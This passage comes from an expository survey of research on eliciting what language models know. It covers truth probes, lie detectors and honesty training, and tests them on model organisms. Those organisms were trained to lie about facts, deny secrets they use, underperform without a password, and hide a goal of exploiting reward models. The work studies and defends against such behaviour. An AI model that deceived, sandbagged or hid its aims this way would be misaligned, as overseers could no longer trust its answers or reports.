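Both probes are consistent, since each one's scores add up to 1, but the probe that reads the word is more confident, so its loss is about 32 times lower. A larger weight on truth would close the gap, and with unlimited weights either probe could bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. But training starts from small weights and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it tends to favour the feature that is already prominent. PCA chooses the word because its variance is larger, at 36 compared with 4 for truth.

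This would explain why the simpler methods came within about a point of CCS in the original experiments. On ordinary questions, truth was often the largest difference between the paired texts, so any method that looks for large differences would find it.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether CCS and PCA give the same answers question by question. If two methods have accuracies a and b and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on a share of questions equal to

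$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

Two methods that are each 80 per cent accurate would agree 68 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict in every case. Two methods that both read the model's beliefs would also share mistakes wherever the model was wrong, so the agreement alone doesn't show that they read something else. Together with the results on random words, though, the agreement suggests that CCS's search for logical consistency contributes little.

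### How many points of view a model represents

Better methods might require more than opposite answers to "Yes" and "No". For example, a probe that classifies two statements as true should also classify the statement that joins them with "and" as true. A pattern based on "Banana" and "Shed" would usually fail this test. But Farquhar and colleagues expect a simulated person's beliefs to pass, because a sensible person who accepts two statements also accepts them together. Further tests of logic would therefore rule out arbitrary patterns but leave the most plausible alternatives to truth, such as a simulated person's beliefs.

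Burns accepted that such rivals exist but expected few of them. Farquhar and colleagues think there could be many, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions believe.

Their experiments do not settle the disagreement, because Burns had made an exception for people the prompt mentions, and every prompt that produced Alice's opinion mentioned Alice. His plan depends on how many points of view a model represents when nobody has asked for one. But the point of view he most wanted to rule out, what people in general would say, is the least likely to need a mention, because it is relevant to almost any text a model predicts.

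Listing the candidates may also be hard. Roger's 20 accurate probes might all have measured one belief, or they might have measured several points of view that agree on easy questions. Burns's procedure requires distinguishing these cases before counting the candidates.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, explain why it is hard to check whether a feature is a belief. If someone keeps putting money into an index fund, we infer that he expects the market to rise, even if he never says so. But a language model only produces text, and anything in the prompt can affect that text, so no prompt can show what the model thinks independently of the conversation. Farquhar and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee finding truth.

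Later versions of the method have mostly dealt with other problems. Schouten and Bloem's exact solution no longer depends on the starting point, so it should avoid finding the review in some runs and "Banana" in others. But it would have to rank one above the other, and favoring strong, opposite scores could still put "Banana" first. Training models to follow instructions seems to help more, judging by T5-FLAN-XXL, although Farquhar and colleagues suspect luck played a part. That model's activations for the topic questions were also visibly grouped by whether a passage was about a company, and this grouping could easily have been the more prominent one.

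### Readings that follow a role

Newer experiments examine the confusion between a model's belief and a character's by asking models to play people with outdated views. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares what models say in such roles with the readings of truth probes. In one example, a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies any knowledge of DNA. Prompts, examples in the prompt and ordinary fine-tuning changed the models' answers but had little effect on the readings. Training that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general, shifted the readings more. These results are encouraging for probes, at least when a user has merely asked for a role.

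Ghosh's November 2026 post, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, reports a less encouraging result. Models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) played a European scholar living in 1500. They called between 41 and 89 per cent of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the role, and the probe readings also shifted towards "true". A probe that shifts in this way cannot expose a role-playing model, because it tracks the character's view rather than what the model would otherwise treat as fact. Differences in the probes or the test statements might explain why Ghosh saw prompting shift the readings while Sturgeon and colleagues saw little change.

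Ghosh then tested whether the models used the directions that the probes read. If v is a direction of length 1 in the activations h, a researcher can remove whatever lies along it:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

If the scholar's false answers depended on the truth directions, removing those directions should have restored the modern answers, but it reduced the effect of the role by only 0 to 13 per cent. Another probe read the activations at the point where the model gave its answer, and its readings correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94. Removing this probe's direction accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. A probe's readings can therefore correlate strongly with an answer even when the direction it reads does little to cause that answer.

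Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removing a few directions also leaves any other copies of the information in place, and Roger's 20 accurate probes suggest there may be many. A model could therefore still use its representation of what is true after losing the directions that one probe reads.

Other interventions have changed what models say. *Caught and Corrected*, a post on a method for detecting and reversing deception, describes a direction computed as the difference between the average activations of honest and deceptive responses. It reports that the direction separated the two kinds of response well in four models, with scores of 0.84 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the direction to the activations pushed models towards the truth even when the prompt told them to keep lying. *Decoding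 Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* describes probes that predict a model's final answer before it writes any reasoning. Pushing the activations along those probes' directions flipped more than half of the answers.

These results are compatible with Ghosh's, because adding a direction shows that it can influence an answer, while removing it tests whether the model needed it. The probes in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* also detect the model's upcoming answer, whether or not it is true. The direction in *Caught and Corrected* comes closer to tracking honesty, but finding it requires responses that researchers can already label as honest or deceptive.

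A model may also not store a belief in a single place. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* (January 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and a separate, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. A truth probe may read the mechanism that judges statements and miss the one the model would use to answer a question about bananas. The encoding can also change with the model's role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that a trait such as assertiveness is represented differently in each role, so a probe fitted on a model's usual assistant role may work less well in another.

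### Correct answers with unstable support

The same question may produce a different internal state each time someone asks it, and roles are an extreme case of this more general problem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured this in 16 models without using truth probes. They varied the wording, format, context and language of 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, and recorded the activations just before the model began answering each version.

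A change of language shifts the activations for every question in a similar way, so they first removed the shared part of each shift, which made up at least 93 per cent of the total. They then measured how far the activations for each question had still moved. If d is that distance divided by the typical distance between two different questions of the same kind, the stability score is, in simplified form,

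$$\text{stability}=\frac{1}{1+d}$$

A score of 0.5 means that rewording a question moved the model's activations as far as switching to a different question typically would. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on factual questions, so on average rewording moved its activations further than a switch typically would, although it answered 81 per cent of the original questions correctly.

Stability was related to later accuracy. Among questions that a similar Qwen model had answered correctly in their original form, it answered 83.8 per cent of the more stable ones correctly in new versions, compared with 66.3 per cent of the less stable ones. Researchers can measure stability without labels, but Shi and colleagues used the answers to select the questions the model first got right, so the result may not carry over to questions without known answers. Stability is a poor guide to accuracy across models, because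 a model can be consistently wrong. Gemma-3-1B answered only 2.2 per cent of the mathematical questions correctly, but its stability score on them was 0.68, higher than the 0.57 of Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 75.6 per cent correctly.

They also tested whether the activations affected the answers by replacing a reworded question's activations with those from the original version. In the last quarter of the layers, this produced the correct answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when the activations came from a different question about the same kind of fact. Late activations therefore carry information about a particular fact that the model can use. But much of what they carry may be the answer the model is about to give, which a user could learn by reading the output.

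### What accuracy on known answers is worth

If a probe is 95 per cent accurate on questions with known answers, it is reasonable to use it to screen more questions of the same kind, in similar prompts, and have people check the important ones. The score shows that the activations contain information about the right answers that the probe can extract. It gives much less support for using the probe on questions beyond human knowledge, where the model's beliefs may differ from what an expert would say.

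Lie detectors can do much worse when the kind of case changes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The two detectors that read activations and the one that used output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only the detector that read the models' written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

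Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe could be right about everything, using a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. A sentence could state that a certain probe will classify that same sentence as false. If the probe classifies it as false, the sentence is true, and if the probe classifies it as true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. This rules out a perfect probe but has little bearing on questions people are likely to ask, such as whether a bank will fail, because their answers don't depend on the probe.

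For those questions, the most informative tests use cases where the true answer differs from the other answers a probe might track. Questions about common misconceptions can separate what is true from what most people think, and prompts featuring a scholar from 1500 can separate the modern view from a character's. A probe that passed both tests could still be tracking expert opinion. To rule that out, researchers would need questions that experts had answered wrongly and that someone later settled, and they would have to keep the corrected answers out of the model's training data.

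## Experiments on models that say less than they know

Researchers rarely have a question that experts got wrong and someone later settled, so they often make their own test cases. They take a model whose knowledge they can establish independently, give it a reason to say something else, and test whether a method without access to the answer can recover it. They call models trained for this purpose model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

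When an elicitation method fails on an ordinary question, the model may be hiding the answer or may never have known it. Researchers can rule out the second explanation if they have already seen the model use the relevant fact. Establishing what the model knows is the hard part, and each experiment does it differently.

### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is not

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In one dataset, the model judges whether a sum is true or false. When the prompt named Alice, the training labels were correct. When it named Bob, the label was "true" only if the result was the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. For example, 22 + 59 = 91 was labeled "true" for Bob because the correct sum is 81. In other datasets,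 Bob takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, or calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. The researchers made 12 datasets and trained eight base models separately on each, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

A probe fitted on Alice's questions might learn to read either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two match on those questions. They differ on Bob's. In the most demanding test, researchers fitted a probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation of developers who can label easy questions and want help with hard ones from a model they don't trust. The measure of difficulty depended on the dataset. For example, a sum counted as harder if the smaller of its numbers was larger.

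Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's the probe had closed:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{Bob}}}{A_{\text{Alice}}-A_{\text{Bob}}}$$

A probe trained to repeat Bob's errors sets the lower limit, A for Bob, with an average score of 0.53. A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts sets the upper limit, with an average score of 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

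| Probe, fitted on Alice's easy questions | Needs labels | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired texts | Yes | 75 |
| Difference in means on paired texts | Yes | 72 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 69 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 68 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 60 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) | No | 54 |
| Top principal component | No | 54 |

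Logistic regression is the usual probe trained on labelled data. A difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average activations of false statements to those of true ones. The best probe recovered 89 per cent when only the name changed and the questions were no harder.

Researchers could fit the label-free methods on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, but doing so made the methods worse. The share recovered fell from 54 to 15 per cent for CCS and to 36 per cent for the top principal component. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On one model, Mistral 7B, it recovered 67 per cent with a single phrasing and nothing with a mixture of phrasings, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87 to 83 per cent. But both label-free methods rarely followed Bob's answers instead of the truth. When they failed, they had usually done badly on Alice's questions too, where a developer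 would notice.

The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on the middle layers tended to give the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe had at least 95 per cent of the best layer's advantage over guessing. A developer could apply this rule using only easy questions with known answers. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it partly because they had seen which layers worked on Bob's questions, so it still needs testing on models that were not used to design it.

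They also tried a version of ARC's idea of looking for unusual mechanisms. They recorded the probe readings from every layer for each of Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question's readings were from that collection. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.94. It worked less well on datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it reflected the change in the model's behaviour and not merely the switch from Alice's name to Bob's. People could use this method to decide when to distrust an answer, but they would need another way to find a better one.

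These results show that a model can keep representing the right answer while it gives a wrong one. It is less certain that the probes detect the model's own view. Unlike the Alice in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, this Alice is always right, because the researchers trained the model on correct labels under her name. A probe that detected what Alice would say would therefore have scored the same as one that detected the truth.

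### Secrets that a model uses and denies

The quirky models gave wrong answers to questions about the outside world. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a piece of information but deny having it. One family gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another answers every question as though the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender. A third follows an encoded instruction but refuses to reveal its contents.

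To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required using those secrets. For example, they asked the first kind of model to hint at a word of its choice, and to succeed it had to pick its secret word consistently. All three kinds of model did about as well as an ordinary model given the secret in its prompt.

A smaller model then acted as the auditor. It saw a single exchange with the secret-keeper, along with the output of a method, and tried to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and it had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction. The black-box methods used only the secret-keeper's input and output text, while the white-box methods also read its activations.

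The best black-box methods changed the text the model had to continue, so that it was no longer answering a question in its usual role. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on direct questions about the gender and the encoded instruction. The methods did much worse with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word, although variations on the methods helped.

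The white-box methods gave the auditor words or descriptions derived from activations in the middle of the network. These usually improved its guesses, while the same readings from the model before training mostly didn't, so the readings did reflect the planted secret. But they helped less than the best black-box methods when the auditor's exchange with the model was a direct question. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to name its word without recalling it, so the activations behind the refusal may not contain the word. White-box methods therefore have to read activations while the model is using what it knows.

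The benchmark makes the auditor's job artificially hard in one way, since a person could probably work out many of these secrets by talking to the model for longer. But it also makes the job easier by telling the auditor what kind of secret there is. Someone who doesn't know whether a model is withholding anything wouldn't have that information.

### Telling lies from mistakes

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared methods in five settings. Two settings used a commercial model with no extra training, so nobody had deliberately trained it to be dishonest.

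| Setting | Model | What it misstates | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to lie, from the MASK test | Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released | Facts that its role gives it a reason to deny | It answers correctly without the pressure |
| Implied harm | Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released | Multiple-choice answers, when the user seems to intend harm | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
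| Password | Sonnet 3.7, trained to do mathematics well only when given a password | Solutions to mathematics problems | With the password, it solves the same problem at least 75 per cent of the time |
| Encrypted instruction | Sonnet 3.7, trained to follow the instruction and deny it | Whether there is an instruction | It obeys new instructions in the same cipher |
| Hidden goal | Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to exploit flaws in the models that score answers | Its aims | It has described them when writing outside its usual role |

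They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone or has the truth in mind at that moment. They chose this definition, which is broader than the everyday one, because lies in this sense are the false statements that someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone.

The study also prohibited task-specific supervision. The methods could not use correct answers to the test questions, examples of honest replies in the test settings, or the key to the cipher, but they could use labelled material on unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues imposed this rule to imitate questions for which people have no answers to use in training, such as those about a model's own plans.

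The rule also helps to separate lies from mistakes. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, then receives general training in honesty that contains nothing about the subject, and afterwards answers correctly. The training cannot have taught it the fact, so the model must already have known it. The change could also occur because any further training makes a model forget its training in dishonesty, but in tests, training on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text had clearly less effect than training in honesty.

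In some of the settings, it is unclear whether the model knows more than it says. The password model almost always answers without the password, so its weaker mathematics might be sincere. In one check, the researchers had the model write the user's next message. The invented user called a wrong solution wrong 77 per cent of the time, but also called a correct one wrong 40 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the model recognises its errors, but it is far from proof. With the hidden-goal model, nobody can be sure how much the model knows about its own aims. Wang and colleagues concede that even in such simplified cases they were not always confident of their ground truth.

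### What made the models more honest

The most effective training in that study used about 10,000 instructions that encourage deception. In one, a car-repair adviser is told to play down serious faults. The researchers trained the models to admit to such instructions, or to admit to misleading a user after doing so. Averaged over the five settings, this raised the share of honest responses from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt to be honest raised it to 65 per cent. The combination reached about 80 per cent or more in three settings. It helped least in the hidden-goal setting, where training alone produced honest answers 36 per cent of the time and prompting alone 10 per cent.

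Lie detection proved harder to improve. Showing a model its own statement and asking whether it contained anything false already gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and using an honesty-trained version of the model as the judge raised this to 0.88. The baseline worked even for models trained to lie, because their training had taught them to tell particular lies but not to defend them when asked in another context. A model that lied consistently would be a harder test, but Wang and colleagues made little effort to build one.

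Probes did poorly. A recipe that had given researchers at Apollo an AUROC of 0.964 on Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.696 on Claude Haiku 3.5, and 0.816 after adjustments. Probes trained on other lies generalised badly to the hidden-goal model. Mallen and colleagues had more success, but they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question. The Anthropic researchers had to use probes trained on unrelated statements, as would anyone without labelled examples of the question at hand. They did find a feature of Haiku's activations that detected every lie in the implied-harm setting, but it represented the correct option in a multiple-choice question, so it is of little use for open questions.

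Another low-effort alternative was to prompt the model for honesty and sample several answers. With the hidden-goal model, at least one of four sampled answers was honest about as often as a single answer was after honesty training. This would be just as useful to an investigator who could check each confession. But if nobody could check the answers, the investigator couldn't tell which of the four conflicting answers was honest.

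### Knowledge that nobody planted

Some developers train models to avoid or misstate certain facts, so researchers can study lies they did not design. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. The two main models, both from the Qwen3 family, sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they seem to have the knowledge. The test used 90 questions on 12 subjects and more than 1,500 facts. The researchers took the facts from an uncensored model's answers and had another model verify them.

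General training in honesty again helped, as did showing the model truthful answers to unrelated questions and changing the format of the text so that the model no longer wrote as a chatbot. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every falsehood. As in the Anthropic study, a model could judge its own statements well, almost as well as an uncensored model could. This time, probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well, so the poor results of probes on Claude do not hold for every model.

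One of the successful methods had the model write what an unbiased AI would say in place of the censored answer. A model playing any role may write things it doesn't treat as true. Here, what it wrote matched what it treated as true well enough for the method to score highly. The researchers could establish this because they had the facts from another source.

A model may also fail to state what it knows although nobody has trained it to conceal anything. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for this in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, and similar facts. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They define knowledge of the fact, relative to a way of scoring answers,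 as

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Knowledge is hidden if a score based on the model's activations gives a higher K than any score based on its output. The output scores tested were the probability that the model would produce an answer, a version of that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true if asked. The activation score came from a probe trained on other questions.

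One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine called B58. Two candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, which gave eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of producing them ordered 3 of the 8 pairs correctly, asking the model to judge each answer ordered 5 correctly, and the probe ordered all 8 correctly. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465, and as a yes-or-no test it would have rejected every candidate. Perfect knowledge in this sense requires only correct ranking, so it is compatible with considerable doubt.

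On average, K was 40 per cent higher for the probe than for the best score based on output. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe had probably not just learned which answers the model tends to give. Its training examples of correct answers were the model's own first choices, so a probe that had learned only this tendency would have ranked an answer the model never gives near the bottom.

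This kind of hidden knowledge needs a different remedy from dishonesty. Asking again or demanding honesty may achieve little if the model almost never generates the right answer. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. When Gekhman and colleagues also added the correct answer to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent, but someone has to know the correct answer to add it. For an open question, the probe could rank only the candidates that people or models had proposed.

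### A method that starts from the answer

The same difficulty is more serious for *MechELK*, which proposes a way to locate, verify and then elicit latent knowledge. To locate the knowledge, it compares the model's activations when the question is followed by the correct answer with those when it is followed by incorrect ones. It picks a layer by copying in activations from the text with the correct answer and measuring how much more likely that answer becomes. It verifies a feature by checking whether strengthening it makes the correct answer more likely. Finally, it strengthens the verified features and reads off the model's answer.

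Every step before the last thus uses the correct answer, so a researcher who did not know it could not run the method as described. A researcher who supplied a wrong answer might find features that push the model towards that answer, and so elicit a falsehood. Running the method with wrong answers would show how often this happens, but none of the five variations in the paper's ablation study does so. The method's accuracy may therefore measure how easily researchers can steer a model towards an answer they already have.

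The reported figures also don't agree with one another. The abstract gives an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent, 6.2 points better than CCS, but the six results in the main table average 83.4 for *MechELK* and 74.0 for CCS, a lead of 9.4 points. The paper claims a 34 per cent reduction in false positives compared with direct probing, but the rates it reports fall from 28.4 to 12.7 per cent, a reduction of 55 per cent. It also credits CCS to Mallen and colleagues, who only tested it. These errors are a reason not to rely on the paper's numbers, even though not all of them favour the method.

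### From planted falsehoods to unknown answers

Planted knowledge can be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose. Comparing each model's activations with those of the original model, even on unrelated text, revealed what the training had been about. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and should leave much weaker and more scattered traces. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft, where white-box methods worked unrealistically well on the secret-word models. They corrected it by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation during training.

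How researchers plant the knowledge also affects which methods seem to work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how interpretable such models are depends strongly on how they were trained. Mallen and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind in the quirky models. The share recovered by their best probe fell from 76 to 69 per cent when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on. A ranking of methods based on one set of planted secrets may therefore not hold for another.

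Some findings do carry over. General honesty training helped with models trained to lie, with a commercial model under pressure and with models censored by their developers. It is reasonable to expect the same training to help with other facts that a model learned from human writing and later learned not to say. There is also little reason to trust a method with something subtler if it cannot recover a word that a model is using to write hints. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that some of the methods they rejected might improve with more work.

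Extrapolating to questions beyond human knowledge is a larger step, because people already knew almost everything the models concealed. A well-informed person could correct Bob's sums, state the facts about Tiananmen Square and name the maker of a bus. ARC's human simulator would therefore have scored as well as its direct translator on these questions.

The encrypted instructions come closest to an exception. An observer without the key sees only a string of letters, so simulating that observer would not reveal what they mean. In one example, the honesty-trained model correctly admitted that its instruction was to treat each moment like high drama. Elicitation can therefore give people information from a model that they could not have worked out unaided. But the researchers had written the instruction and taught the model the cipher, so they could recognise a true confession. None of these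 experiments tested a conclusion that a model had reached by itself and the researchers did not already have.

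## Training with weak supervisors or none

Those researchers had the correct answers and trained models to hide them. Developers of a model that knows more than people would want it to answer correctly, but they might have only faulty labels to train it with, labels for easy questions, or no labels. Researchers can imitate this situation on ordinary tasks by withholding the correct labels during training, then using them to measure how much of the model's ability the training brought out.

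### A small model in place of people

If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people cannot reliably judge whether the code is safe to run, so the labels they provide for training will contain mistakes. In 2023, models were not far enough ahead of people for researchers to study this directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used an analogy, in which a small model supervises a large one as people might supervise a superhuman one. (The team worked at OpenAI, and its first author had also led the work on CCS.)

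A large model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels might simply learn to copy the supervisor, mistakes included. But it may already have learned the task well from human text, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task to do. The model could then become more accurate than the labels, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label questions it has not seen.
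2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. Its score is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling 80. The student has recovered (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 60 per cent of the gap. A student no better than its supervisor recovers nothing. The measure is a poor guide to reliability by itself, since this student still gets 28 questions in 100 wrong. Setting the ceiling also requires correct labels, so nobody could calculate the measure for questions that people can't check.

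Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, none of them trained as chatbots. The computing power used to pretrain them ranged over seven orders of magnitude. Current models are far stronger than any of these, but researchers can repeat the comparison between supervisor and student at any level of capability.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
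| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles, finding the best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Using models of intermediate size as successive supervisors |
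| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination. The results were weakest on the task closest to real practice, which was training reward models, the models of human preferences that developers use to train chatbots. A student that recovers a tenth of the gap leaves most of its ability unused. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

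The reward for confidence is an extra term in the loss. Suppose the supervisor labels a statement false while the student gives it a 90 per cent chance of being true. Ordinary training pushes the student towards "false", but the extra term reinforces the student's own prediction. With this term, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on the language tasks. Because the term reinforces whatever the student already favours, it could also entrench a misconception. It slightly reduced the accuracy of smaller students, and none of the improvements worked on every task.

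### How much the student copies

Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They often agreed with their supervisor on a larger share of questions than the supervisor got right, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. When the gap between the models was large, more training could make this worse. On the preference task, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 points more of the gap on that task and 15 points more on the language tasks, but only someone with the correct answers could know when to stop.

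Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging for ordinary training, but the result may depend on whose mistakes they are. Training on human writing gives a model like GPT-4 a lot of practice at predicting people, but no particular practice at predicting how a much smaller model goes wrong. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the two main weaknesses of their analogy. In their early experiments with artificial errors, students also generalised better when the errors were hard to imitate. Common human misconceptions may be among the easiest errors for a language model to imitate.

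The other shortcoming is that GPT-4's training data probably included many questions like those in the tests, along with good human answers. A superhuman model's knowledge may include things people have never written down, which could be harder to elicit. As a partial check, the researchers had an older image classifier, AlexNet, supervise a stronger vision model that had been trained on pictures without category labels. The stronger model became much more accurate than its supervisor. So in at least one case, a model could outperform its supervisor without prior exposure to labelled answers, although recognising what is in a picture is something people can already do.

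Training on faulty labels also made correct answers easier to find in the model's activations. On a selection of the language tasks, probes fitted with correct labels to the original model's final activations averaged 72 per cent accuracy. Probes fitted the same way after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels averaged 78 per cent, while a model fine-tuned on correct labels averaged 82. A student's activations can therefore reflect the right answers more clearly than its training labels did, though fitting these probes again required correct answers.

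### Labels that a model makes for itself

A student can learn its supervisor's errors, so it might do better without a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). A model labels a set of claims as true or false, and the method searches for the labels that fit together best. The researchers then train the model on those labels.

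Labels fit together if the model can predict each one from the others. To measure this, ICM hides one label, shows the model the rest as examples, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for each claim and adds up the logarithms:

$$P(D)=\sum_i \ln p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}\big)$$

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and D is the whole labelled set. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises, such as whether the arithmetic is correct. But it can also be high if every label is "true", so ICM subtracts the number of contradictions, I(D). It counts a contradiction when, for example, two different answers to the same sum are both labelled true, or when reply A is better than B and B is also better than A. The full score is

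$$U(D)=\alpha\,P(D)-I(D)$$

In an invented example with three claims, the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other two, so P is 3 × ln 0.9, or about −0.32. If someone reverses one label, the model might give that label a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.7 each, which lowers P to about −3.02. The score multiplies P by the weight α, which starts at 50, so the reversal lowers the score by 135 points, while a contradiction lowers it by only a point or two. This may be why maximising the score alone left many contradictions, and the method has a separate step to remove them.

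Testing every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually.

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label the model considers most likely in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims involved and keep the best one.
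5. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

Keeping some harmful changes early on helps the search escape from a poor start. With the published settings, the search has a 61 per cent chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 5 at the first step, and about a 2 per cent chance at the thousandth. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately, because later steps corrected many of them.

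The search takes two to four steps per claim on average. The researchers then either fine-tune the model on the finished labels or fit as many labelled claims as they can into its prompt, and test it on new questions. CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups of statements is true. ICM has less trouble with this because it labels claims with the words "True" and "False", which the model has already learned to use.

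### Results without human labels

Wen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on labels from different sources, using versions of Llama 3.1 that had no chatbot training. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with proposed solutions. In Alpaca, the model chooses the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They also compared ICM with CCS probes on three of the tasks. The figures are the percentages of new questions answered correctly.

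| Task | Correct labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels | Human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | – | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | – | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | – | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – | – |

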